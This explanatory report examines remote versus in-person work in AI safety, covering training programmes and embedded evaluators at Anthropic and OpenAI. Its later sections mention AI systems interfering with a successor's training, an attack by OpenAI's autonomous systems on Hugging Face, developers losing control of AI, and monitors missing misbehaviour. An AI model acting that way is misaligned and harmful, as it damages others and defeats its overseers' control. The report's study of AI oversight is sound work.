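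Arb estimated that the camp spent roughly $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher, with a wider range of $6,000 to $60,000. For comparison, it calculated that grants for retraining in AI safety cost about $53,000 a year. Arb disclosed that one of its founders was a camp alumnus who credited the camp with his own move into the field. It named Fabien Roger, then at Redwood Research, as a typical example of the eight. Anthropic now lists him as a possible mentor for its fellows.

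Arb chose online camps partly to avoid differences caused by location, so its results can't show whether an in-person camp would have done better. A participant in the 2021–22 camp, commenting on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, found the camp less valuable than MATS but wasn't surprised, since MATS was full-time and in person. They also thought the camp's online, part-time format made it much easier to join.

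SPAR has taken remote mentoring furthest. Its students spend 5 to 20 hours a week for three months on a project with an experienced researcher, and the spring 2026 round offered more than 130 projects. Some mentors work at Google DeepMind or MIRI. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for a later round that year and expected to accept well over 500 people.

Kairos found around 80 people who had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. That total includes people from university groups and in-person workshops as well as SPAR, its remote mentoring programme, so it doesn't show how well remote mentoring works. After taking over a series of workshops, Kairos concluded that a few days in person was the best way it knew to get people who already understood AI risk to change careers. It planned six workshops of about 30 people each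 between June and November 2026. SPAR lets hundreds of people try research, and the workshops are meant to help some of them decide whether to change careers.

MATS runs its main phase in person and offers a longer extension that fellows can do remotely. In 2024, 36 people did the extension after ten weeks in the main programme. About 16 worked from a shared office in London, 4 from FAR.Labs in Berkeley and 16 remotely. MATS reports that the remote group mainly cited visas and personal reasons for working remotely, and that some who were already in the United States preferred not to work in Berkeley.

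Three quarters of the whole group published something, counting blog posts and code. The retrospective is inconsistent about the share with peer-reviewed work, implying either 43% or 57%. Five months later, 11 of the 18 people who answered a survey were working full-time on AI safety. MATS did not break down any of these results by location. Such a breakdown would have been imprecise anyway, because the larger groups had 16 people each, and one more person with a paper would have raised a group's rate by about six percentage points.

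Still, nearly half of a cohort continued their projects remotely during the extension without anybody dropping out, though they had already found a mentor, met their colleagues and chosen a topic. One alumna thought the extension was the most valuable part of the program because it left more time for independent work and for collaborating with people from other research groups. But MATS noted that remote fellows needed more help making connections.

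Anthropic's fellowship allows remote work from the beginning, for fellows in the United States, Britain or Canada. Fellows can also work from shared spaces in Berkeley or London, where mentors visit. Each fellow spends four months on a research project with a mentor from the company. They mostly use open models and public interfaces, so they can run their experiments outside Anthropic's offices. Anthropic (2026) reports that over 80% of fellows in one earlier cohort produced papers and that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received full-time job offers, but it does not give separate figures for remote fellows. Fellows who accept an offer must follow the company's usual attendance rule.

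The fellowship is also by far the most expensive of these programmes. The stipend of $3,850 a week comes to about $67,000 over four months, and computing adds about $60,000. AI Safety Camp cost between $600 and $3,000 a participant, according to Arb.

### Why the results are hard to compare

The in-person programmes report better outcomes, but they also choose their participants more carefully and take more of their time.

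| Programme | Setting | Hours per person | Places offered | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, 2022 | online | 25–40 in current courses | 76% of applicants | 20 of 342 judged to have entered the field because of it |
| AI Safety Camp, three online camps | online | part-time | not published | 8 of 101 plausibly changed career |
| SPAR, 2026 | online | 65–260 | over 8% | no separate figure |
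| MATS, 2026 | mostly in person | 480 | about 5% | about 80% of all alumni work in AI safety or security |
| Anthropic Fellows, 2026 | either | about 690 | not published | 25–50% of earlier cohorts got job offers from Anthropic |

The last column also combines different measures. BlueDot and Arb tried to count people who would not otherwise have entered the field, while MATS counts everyone now in it. By MATS's looser measure, BlueDot's result would be 36%.

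Selection can make in-person work look better even when location has no effect. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who mentors at MATS, uses a remote training phase to help choose who continues. For summer 2026 he planned to take about 32 people for five weeks online and then about 8 for twelve weeks in person. Suppose only 8 of the 32 would write a good paper, wherever they worked, and 6 of them are among the 8 Nanda picks. The in-person group would have a success rate of 75% (6 of 8) and the others 8% (2 of 24), even though working in Berkeley made no difference.

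Selection can also make remote work look better. For its next round, MATS will accept remote participants only if they are "exceptional candidates", so they might outperform their colleagues in Berkeley because they had to be stronger to get in. But people who work remotely because they can't get a visa may have poor job figures later even if their research was excellent, since the same visa problem limits where they can be hired.

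Nobody has used the available records to answer this question. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She recommended using the programmes' existing admission scores to compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those narrowly rejected. Because cohorts are small, several programmes would have to pool their data.

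Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, replied that the programme's main aim was to get talented people into safety careers quickly, whether or not they would have got there eventually. He also resisted a suggestion to admit people randomly from among the best applicants, because choosing weaker ones would be too great a loss when the field might have only a few years left. That objection doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's design, which uses decisions already made. The same records could also help researchers study remote work. Fellows who planned to come to Berkeley but couldn't get a visa would make a better comparison group than fellows who chose to stay at home, provided their scores and mentors were similar.

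### Remote employers in 2026

Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses mathematics to study how AI systems develop during training, is remote-first. Its roughly 20 people are spread across time zones, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London for those who want to work alongside colleagues. In *Research Scientist and Research Engineer roles*, Timaeus promises most staff only two or three hours of scheduled meetings a week. Everyone meets at two retreats a year. But an in-person programme, MATS, helped Timaeus get started, and co-founder Jesse Hoogland thought it had probably brought the research agenda forward by more than a year.

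MIRI is a weaker example than its history suggests, because it does not seem to have published what came of its 2021 plan to let some staff live elsewhere. Since then, its work has also shifted from mathematical theory to public communication and governance research. A 2026 notice for a communications job lists the role as on-site in Berkeley. One vacancy doesn't establish the policy for all staff, but it isn't evidence that MIRI found writing easy to manage remotely.

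Epoch AI collects data on AI and forecasts its progress, work that people can share in files and check independently. A job board lists its *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers, engineers and data analysts, as open to people worldwide. There is no published account of how distance affects Epoch's output.

FAR.AI is the best evidence that a research organisation can employ both remote and on-site staff. It has grown to more than 40 people and published over 40 papers since 2022, though it does not say how many of the papers came from remote staff. *Research Lead* (2026), a job advert from April, offers the choice of Berkeley, Singapore or remote work from most countries, and the person hired would lead a whole team. The job board labels the position "on-site" despite the advert's text, so such labels are not a reliable way to count remote jobs. FAR.AI does require staff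 to be present when the work is physical. For example, the manager of its co-working space has to be there every day.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how advanced AI could cause suffering on a vast scale, has also been open to remote work. Around early 2023, one of its staff commented under *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF* that the Center had one fully remote fellow the previous year. A single fellow is little evidence of how well the arrangement works.

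Other policies in 2026 are mixed. MATS's notice for summer 2026 listed Berkeley, London and remote participation as options, depending on the mentor, but its next call reserved remote participation for exceptional candidates. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* is less strict, saying that many mentors are open to remote participation, especially for people with family obligations. Kairos remains remote-first, with three retreats a year and a "center of gravity in the Bay Area". Principles of Intelligence, another nonprofit, was hiring for mostly remote jobs but ran its training programmes entirely in person in London. It wanted its research manager in London too, and preferred long-term staff to live near London or San Francisco.

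### The case against requiring relocation

Someone who did not want to move started the discussion about jobs outside London and San Francisco. One reply asked how anybody could care about the most consequential events in human history and then decline to help because of where they would have to live. Another commenter argued that if the problem is that important, employers should be more willing to tolerate remote staff, since willingness to move is a poor guide to research ability.

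Visa restrictions are the hardest obstacle because neither enthusiasm nor a high salary removes them. In the 2024 MATS survey, between 30% and 50% of the 16 respondents raised concerns about visas or geography, including the lack of local research groups in places such as India. Remote programmes don't always help. A researcher living in India can join SPAR or AI Safety Camp from home, but remote Anthropic fellows must be in the United States, Britain or Canada with permission to work there, and Anthropic doesn't sponsor their visas. MATS in Berkeley might be easier for that researcher to join, because it provides J-1 visas.

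Financial barriers to moving are easier to remove than family ones. MATS pays for travel and housing and adds a stipend of $1,600 a week, so its fellows don't have to risk their savings on a move. But people with a three-month grant may still have a partner who would need a new job, or an elderly parent who would have to move too. Under an earlier LessWrong question about remote hiring, an Australian who had to stay near family described looking for alignment work at every change of job and ending up in ordinary industry each time. Others could move but would be miserable. One former Bay Area resident had been so unhappy there that they refused to spend what might be their last years in such a place.

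In *12th Edition of AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt Ellen argues that a remote programme also brings in people with different backgrounds, such as law and hardware design, and that the field needs them because its researchers are still confused about its basic questions. He was raising money for the camp, but the argument is reasonable. If everyone spends a year among the same few hundred people before working in the field, they may all overlook the same things.

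The main counterargument is that remote staff get less done. A member of the LessWrong team guessed that its three people might lose 30% to 40% of their performance if they worked apart, even if they only built ordinary website features. With a loss of that size, a remote candidate on the same salary would have to be 1.4 to 1.7 times as productive as a local one to be worth hiring. The loss would be greater for research that depends on unwritten context.

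Salaries are not the same, though. If remote work costs a share *d* of a person's output, an employer choosing between two equally able people gets more for its money from the remote one when:

$$d < 1 - \frac{\text{remote salary}}{\text{local salary}}$$

Kairos pays up to $195,000 for its senior roles in most places and up to $270,000 in the Bay Area. At those salaries, a remote employee is better value if the loss from working remotely is below about 28%, which is slightly less than the LessWrong estimate. That estimate is one person's guess about one small team, and the Trip.com trial found no loss from two days a week at home. But the formula leaves out the time that managers, who are scarce, spend keeping remote staff informed.

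The field's loss when someone can't move also depends on who takes the job instead. SPAR drew 6,000 applicants in a single round, so an employer can probably find another promising beginner who is willing to relocate. Experienced researchers and managers are much harder to replace, and Zurek's review of talent needs, which Thomas-Walters cites, found the field short of them. They are also more likely to have partners with careers and children in school, and studies of remote work suggest that they lose the least by working apart. A relocation rule is therefore easiest to defend for junior staff.

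## Which AI safety work still depends on being present?

Some safety work may require even experienced people to be in the same place. Colleagues may rely on knowledge that none of them has written down. An AI company may keep its unreleased models and internal records where outsiders can't access them remotely. Decision-makers in companies and governments may listen more to someone they see often. These reasons don't all favour the same location. A team can share unwritten knowledge in any town where its members live, but an evaluator who needs OpenAI's training records must go where OpenAI keeps them or persuade the company to send them.

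### Work that is hard to write down

The LessWrong team member who guessed at a 30% to 40% loss from remote work had earlier enjoyed working remotely for a technology company. That company planned its projects a quarter at a time, and distance made little difference to most of them, but it was a real hindrance on a couple of later projects that involved more people.

LessWrong's three staff, by contrast, spent a good part of their time working backwards from the goal of solving alignment to what they should do next. When the comment appeared, they had set aside most of their website work for two weeks of alignment research. The 30% to 40% estimate did not cover this open-ended work. The commenter gave no figure for it, but thought that saying it benefits from co-location was an understatement.

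A programmer with a clear specification can work alone for days, but someone deciding whether the project is worth doing has to know why colleagues rejected the previous three ideas, and may need to ask them several times in an afternoon. The writer thought that LessWrong was an extreme case, but that most alignment organisations had a similar problem because they are small, have little time for management and work in a field without settled methods.

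The guess seems right about the kind of work, but it concerned three people who already worked together in person. A team that had always been remote would have developed other habits, such as keeping better notes. The writer also changed their mind only after looking for remote alignment work and finding nothing suitable, so they may partly have been accepting a choice that employers had made for them.

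Better notes help large groups more than small ones. If explaining a decision in writing takes three hours and saves each reader half an hour of questions, it saves time overall only when more than six people read it. In a team of three, only two people would read the explanation, and it would be out of date if the plan changed two weeks later. EleutherAI could run on written channels because it had many volunteers and a goal that stayed the same for two years. A small team has good reason to talk instead, even though newcomers elsewhere would have learned from written notes.

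Regular visits are another possible remedy, and their value depends on how long a team can wait to settle a question. Suppose questions come up at random and a team can settle some of them only face to face. With two short retreats a year, as at Timaeus, the team waits 13 weeks on average to settle such a question. With three, as at Kairos, it waits almost nine. A team that spends one week in every four together waits only about eight days on average, because a quarter of the questions come up while everyone is there and the rest take an average of a week and a half to reach the next visit. Retreats are therefore frequent enough for choosing a year's research agenda, but a two-week burst of research would end long before the next one.

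None of this work requires a hub. MIRI's researchers felt they worked better in 2020 while living with a few colleagues in the countryside. Shared context is a reason for a team to live near each other, but it gives them little reason to choose one city over another.

### How much can outsiders see without moving in?

Evaluators obtained a good deal of secret information before any company announced plans to embed them. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its written questions and let it interview key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text.

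Reviewers can sometimes find serious faults from documents alone. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that anyone with the survey data could have found remotely. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and judged that Anthropic's report had not established it.

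The best argument for going further is that reviewing documents and testing finished models misses much of what can go wrong. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator of AI models, points out that a model can cause harm inside a company long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the 2026 attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

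In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, evaluators from several organisations would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research AI itself performs. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic said it was giving evaluators access because it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, as some of it would help malicious actors or competitors.

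Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They had about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's publication of its findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

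Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's assessment at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, or a little over half a year of work for one person. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, computing, headcount and the use of AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use all of Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

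### What needs a building, and what needs only permission?

Most of what METR did at Anthropic could in principle be done from elsewhere if the company allowed it.

| What an evaluator wants to do | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Read private reports and data | permission |
| Hold a planned interview | permission and a video call |
| Test an unreleased model | permission and a connection the company trusts |
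| Read staff messages | permission, and probably a company device |
| See how staff handle a warning | records for the outline, presence for the rest |
| Learn something nobody thought to mention | frequent informal contact |

The last two rows are the best case for working on site. An evaluator can ask prepared questions by phone, but a colleague at the next desk may mention a problem the evaluator hadn't thought to ask about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar point about talking to employees in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026): "They help you find your blind spots."

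Security concerns can mean that someone with permission to do the work must also be in a particular place to do it. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had targeted its systems twice that year. In March they stole a key for using publicly available models and ran up substantial charges. In May they probed METR's public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally left exposed. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

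AI companies have a reasonable case for keeping unreleased models and training records on their own equipment. Every copy sent to an evaluator gives attackers another target, and a nonprofit can't defend itself as well as a company with thousands of staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists "a secure, on-site environment" among its protocols for outside assessors.

Companies can also set security rules for work done outside the company. Anthropic set security practices for the organisations that test its models after incidents in a testing partner's infrastructure, according to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell. By default, the tests should run in a sealed environment with no internet access except to the model. Such rules suit an evaluator who only needs to query a model, but they are less useful for someone who wants to search millions of training records,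 because the company would have to copy the records or open them to a remote connection.

An evaluator who needs a secure room could work away from headquarters, because a company could provide the same locked-down computers in any office it trusts. Security alone therefore doesn't require evaluators to live near San Francisco.

### Presence did not secure publication

METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate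 to 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions. It included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

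Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival would want evidence about how a company doubled its pace. The public also has a strong interest in that evidence. Because Anthropic decides what counts as sensitive, outsiders can't tell whether it redacted more than it needed to.

Outside reviews had done better on this measure. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to block the whole review but removed nothing. The four companies in the spring exercise also redacted little that mattered to METR's conclusions, with some exceptions that METR noted.

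Working inside a company did not necessarily make METR less able to inform the public, even though people inside see more secrets and so can publish a smaller share of what they know. Suppose an outside reviewer sees 10 pieces of evidence and can publish them all, while an embedded reviewer sees the same 10 plus 30 confidential ones, and can publish 5 of the 30. The company has redacted 25 of the embedded reviewer's 40 pieces, but readers get 15 pieces instead of 10. If they trust the evaluator, they also get a conclusion informed by the other 25.

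Readers did learn something from METR's access in this case. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a true value above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

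The difference mattered under Anthropic's own safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR needed the private report to notice the difference, but Anthropic could have sent that report to Berkeley.

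### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations: Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire, which analyses what happens inside a model as it works.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
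|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 weeks for the first assessment | four months | six weeks |
| Access | close to that of internal risk teams, with some limits | selected models, training records and staff | a handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Limits on publishing | redactions in agreed categories | redactions, and rules on using what staff tell them | redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

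Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. If all six work full-time, that comes to about 104 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR spent on its first assessment at Anthropic. The assessors face tighter limits on what they can see and whom they can talk to than on how many of them can work on site.

Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. According to an Apollo statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they can't publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Von Arx complained to NPR that only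 two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

These rules remove much of the benefit of being there. Someone who sits among OpenAI's staff but can't chat with most of them about work misses the informal contact that a video call can't provide. The remaining benefit is access to secure computers, which OpenAI could offer in another city.

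OpenAI replied that the industry did not yet have standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and the questions they would investigate, but argued that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. That judgement is hard to dispute, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the group's access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

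Access to a single training run can still be enough to answer a question about that run. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, search the records and test intermediate versions of the model. This could settle whether OpenAI's monitors missed something in the run, but not whether a different run had a worse problem.

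Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, which was due to begin in early December. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That record should make it easier to tell a sensible security limit from an attempt to avoid scrutiny, provided OpenAI doesn't redact the details.

### Does being nearby help to influence decisions?

Goodfire's main audience at OpenAI is the company's own researchers, who are supposed to use its findings to make models safer. Working together probably helps most here. A researcher who finds a fault during training can show it to the person running the experiment that afternoon and answer objections before the next run begins. A paper published months later would reach more people, but too late to change that run.

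Influence over executives seems to depend more on formal rights. Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company's safety work. It can also take disputes about access or redactions to executives and then to the committee. A written agreement gives Transluce these rights, which it would keep if its staff worked in another country.

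Working permanently in a company's office doesn't guarantee influence either. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. The three later said they worried that the company was retreating from its promise to embed evaluators. Their case shows that an employer can abruptly end an insider's influence. It doesn't prove that insiders lack influence, because successful persuasion inside a company rarely becomes public.

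Governments are easier to work with from far away. METR is a partner of Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the European AI Office, without having moved to Britain or continental Europe. In September 2026, representatives of METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and Hugging Face briefed the House science committee about incidents in which developers lost control of AI systems. A briefing takes a day or two of someone's time. By publishing its November assessment, METR also prompted calls for new regulation within days.

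People who draft laws or advise ministers every day have to answer questions at short notice and know which official is about to make a decision. It makes sense for them to live in Washington, London or Brussels, and living in Berkeley wouldn't help. A researcher with an important finding can visit those capitals or work with someone who already lives in one.

### Can evaluators be close and independent?

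*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a Berkeley research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside, and Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to withdraw altogether.

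The comparison with accountants is fair, and it shows a drawback of concentrating the community in one place. Evaluators and company researchers who share houses, friends and lunch tables exchange information easily, but they may also find it harder to accuse each other of recklessness. This problem existed before METR moved into Anthropic's offices, and most of those friendships would remain if its staff went back to Constellation.

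Money is less of a concern. METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either. METR reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't need a fee from any one company to survive.

An evaluation team working at Anthropic needs the company's permission to come back. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, but a team that uses its computers and desks, and stays only as long as it allows, is operationally dependent on it. Anthropic compares this arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them.

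METR's record is somewhat reassuring. In May, it told Anthropic that the evidence in a risk report was inadequate. In November, after working in the company's offices, it disclosed the redactions and suggested that Anthropic might have missed its own warning threshold. Gyges, writing in September, couldn't have considered the November findings. Still, METR agreed with Anthropic both times that the risk of catastrophe was low. Without the redacted evidence, a reader can't tell whether a more distant evaluator would have reached a harsher conclusion.

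Using several evaluators would help if their interests and friendships differed. Suppose that each has a 30% chance of leaving out an awkward finding. If three of them decide independently, the chance that all three leave it out is less than 3%:

$$0.3^3 = 0.027$$

If the same friends, donors and hopes of future access influence all three, the chance could be close to 30%. Evaluators who live outside the Bay Area and have spent their careers elsewhere would therefore add more than another team from the same Berkeley building, though they would need enough expertise and access to do the evaluation. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has also stressed repeatable methods, but repeating a test may require a copy of the model, which companies are reluctant to release.

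OpenAI's rules include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, and the company must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. This lets OpenAI screen them for conflicts, which is sensible, but it also gives the company a say in who examines it. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A legal right of entry would stop a company from ending an assessment it disliked, but evaluators would still have to disclose whom they live with.
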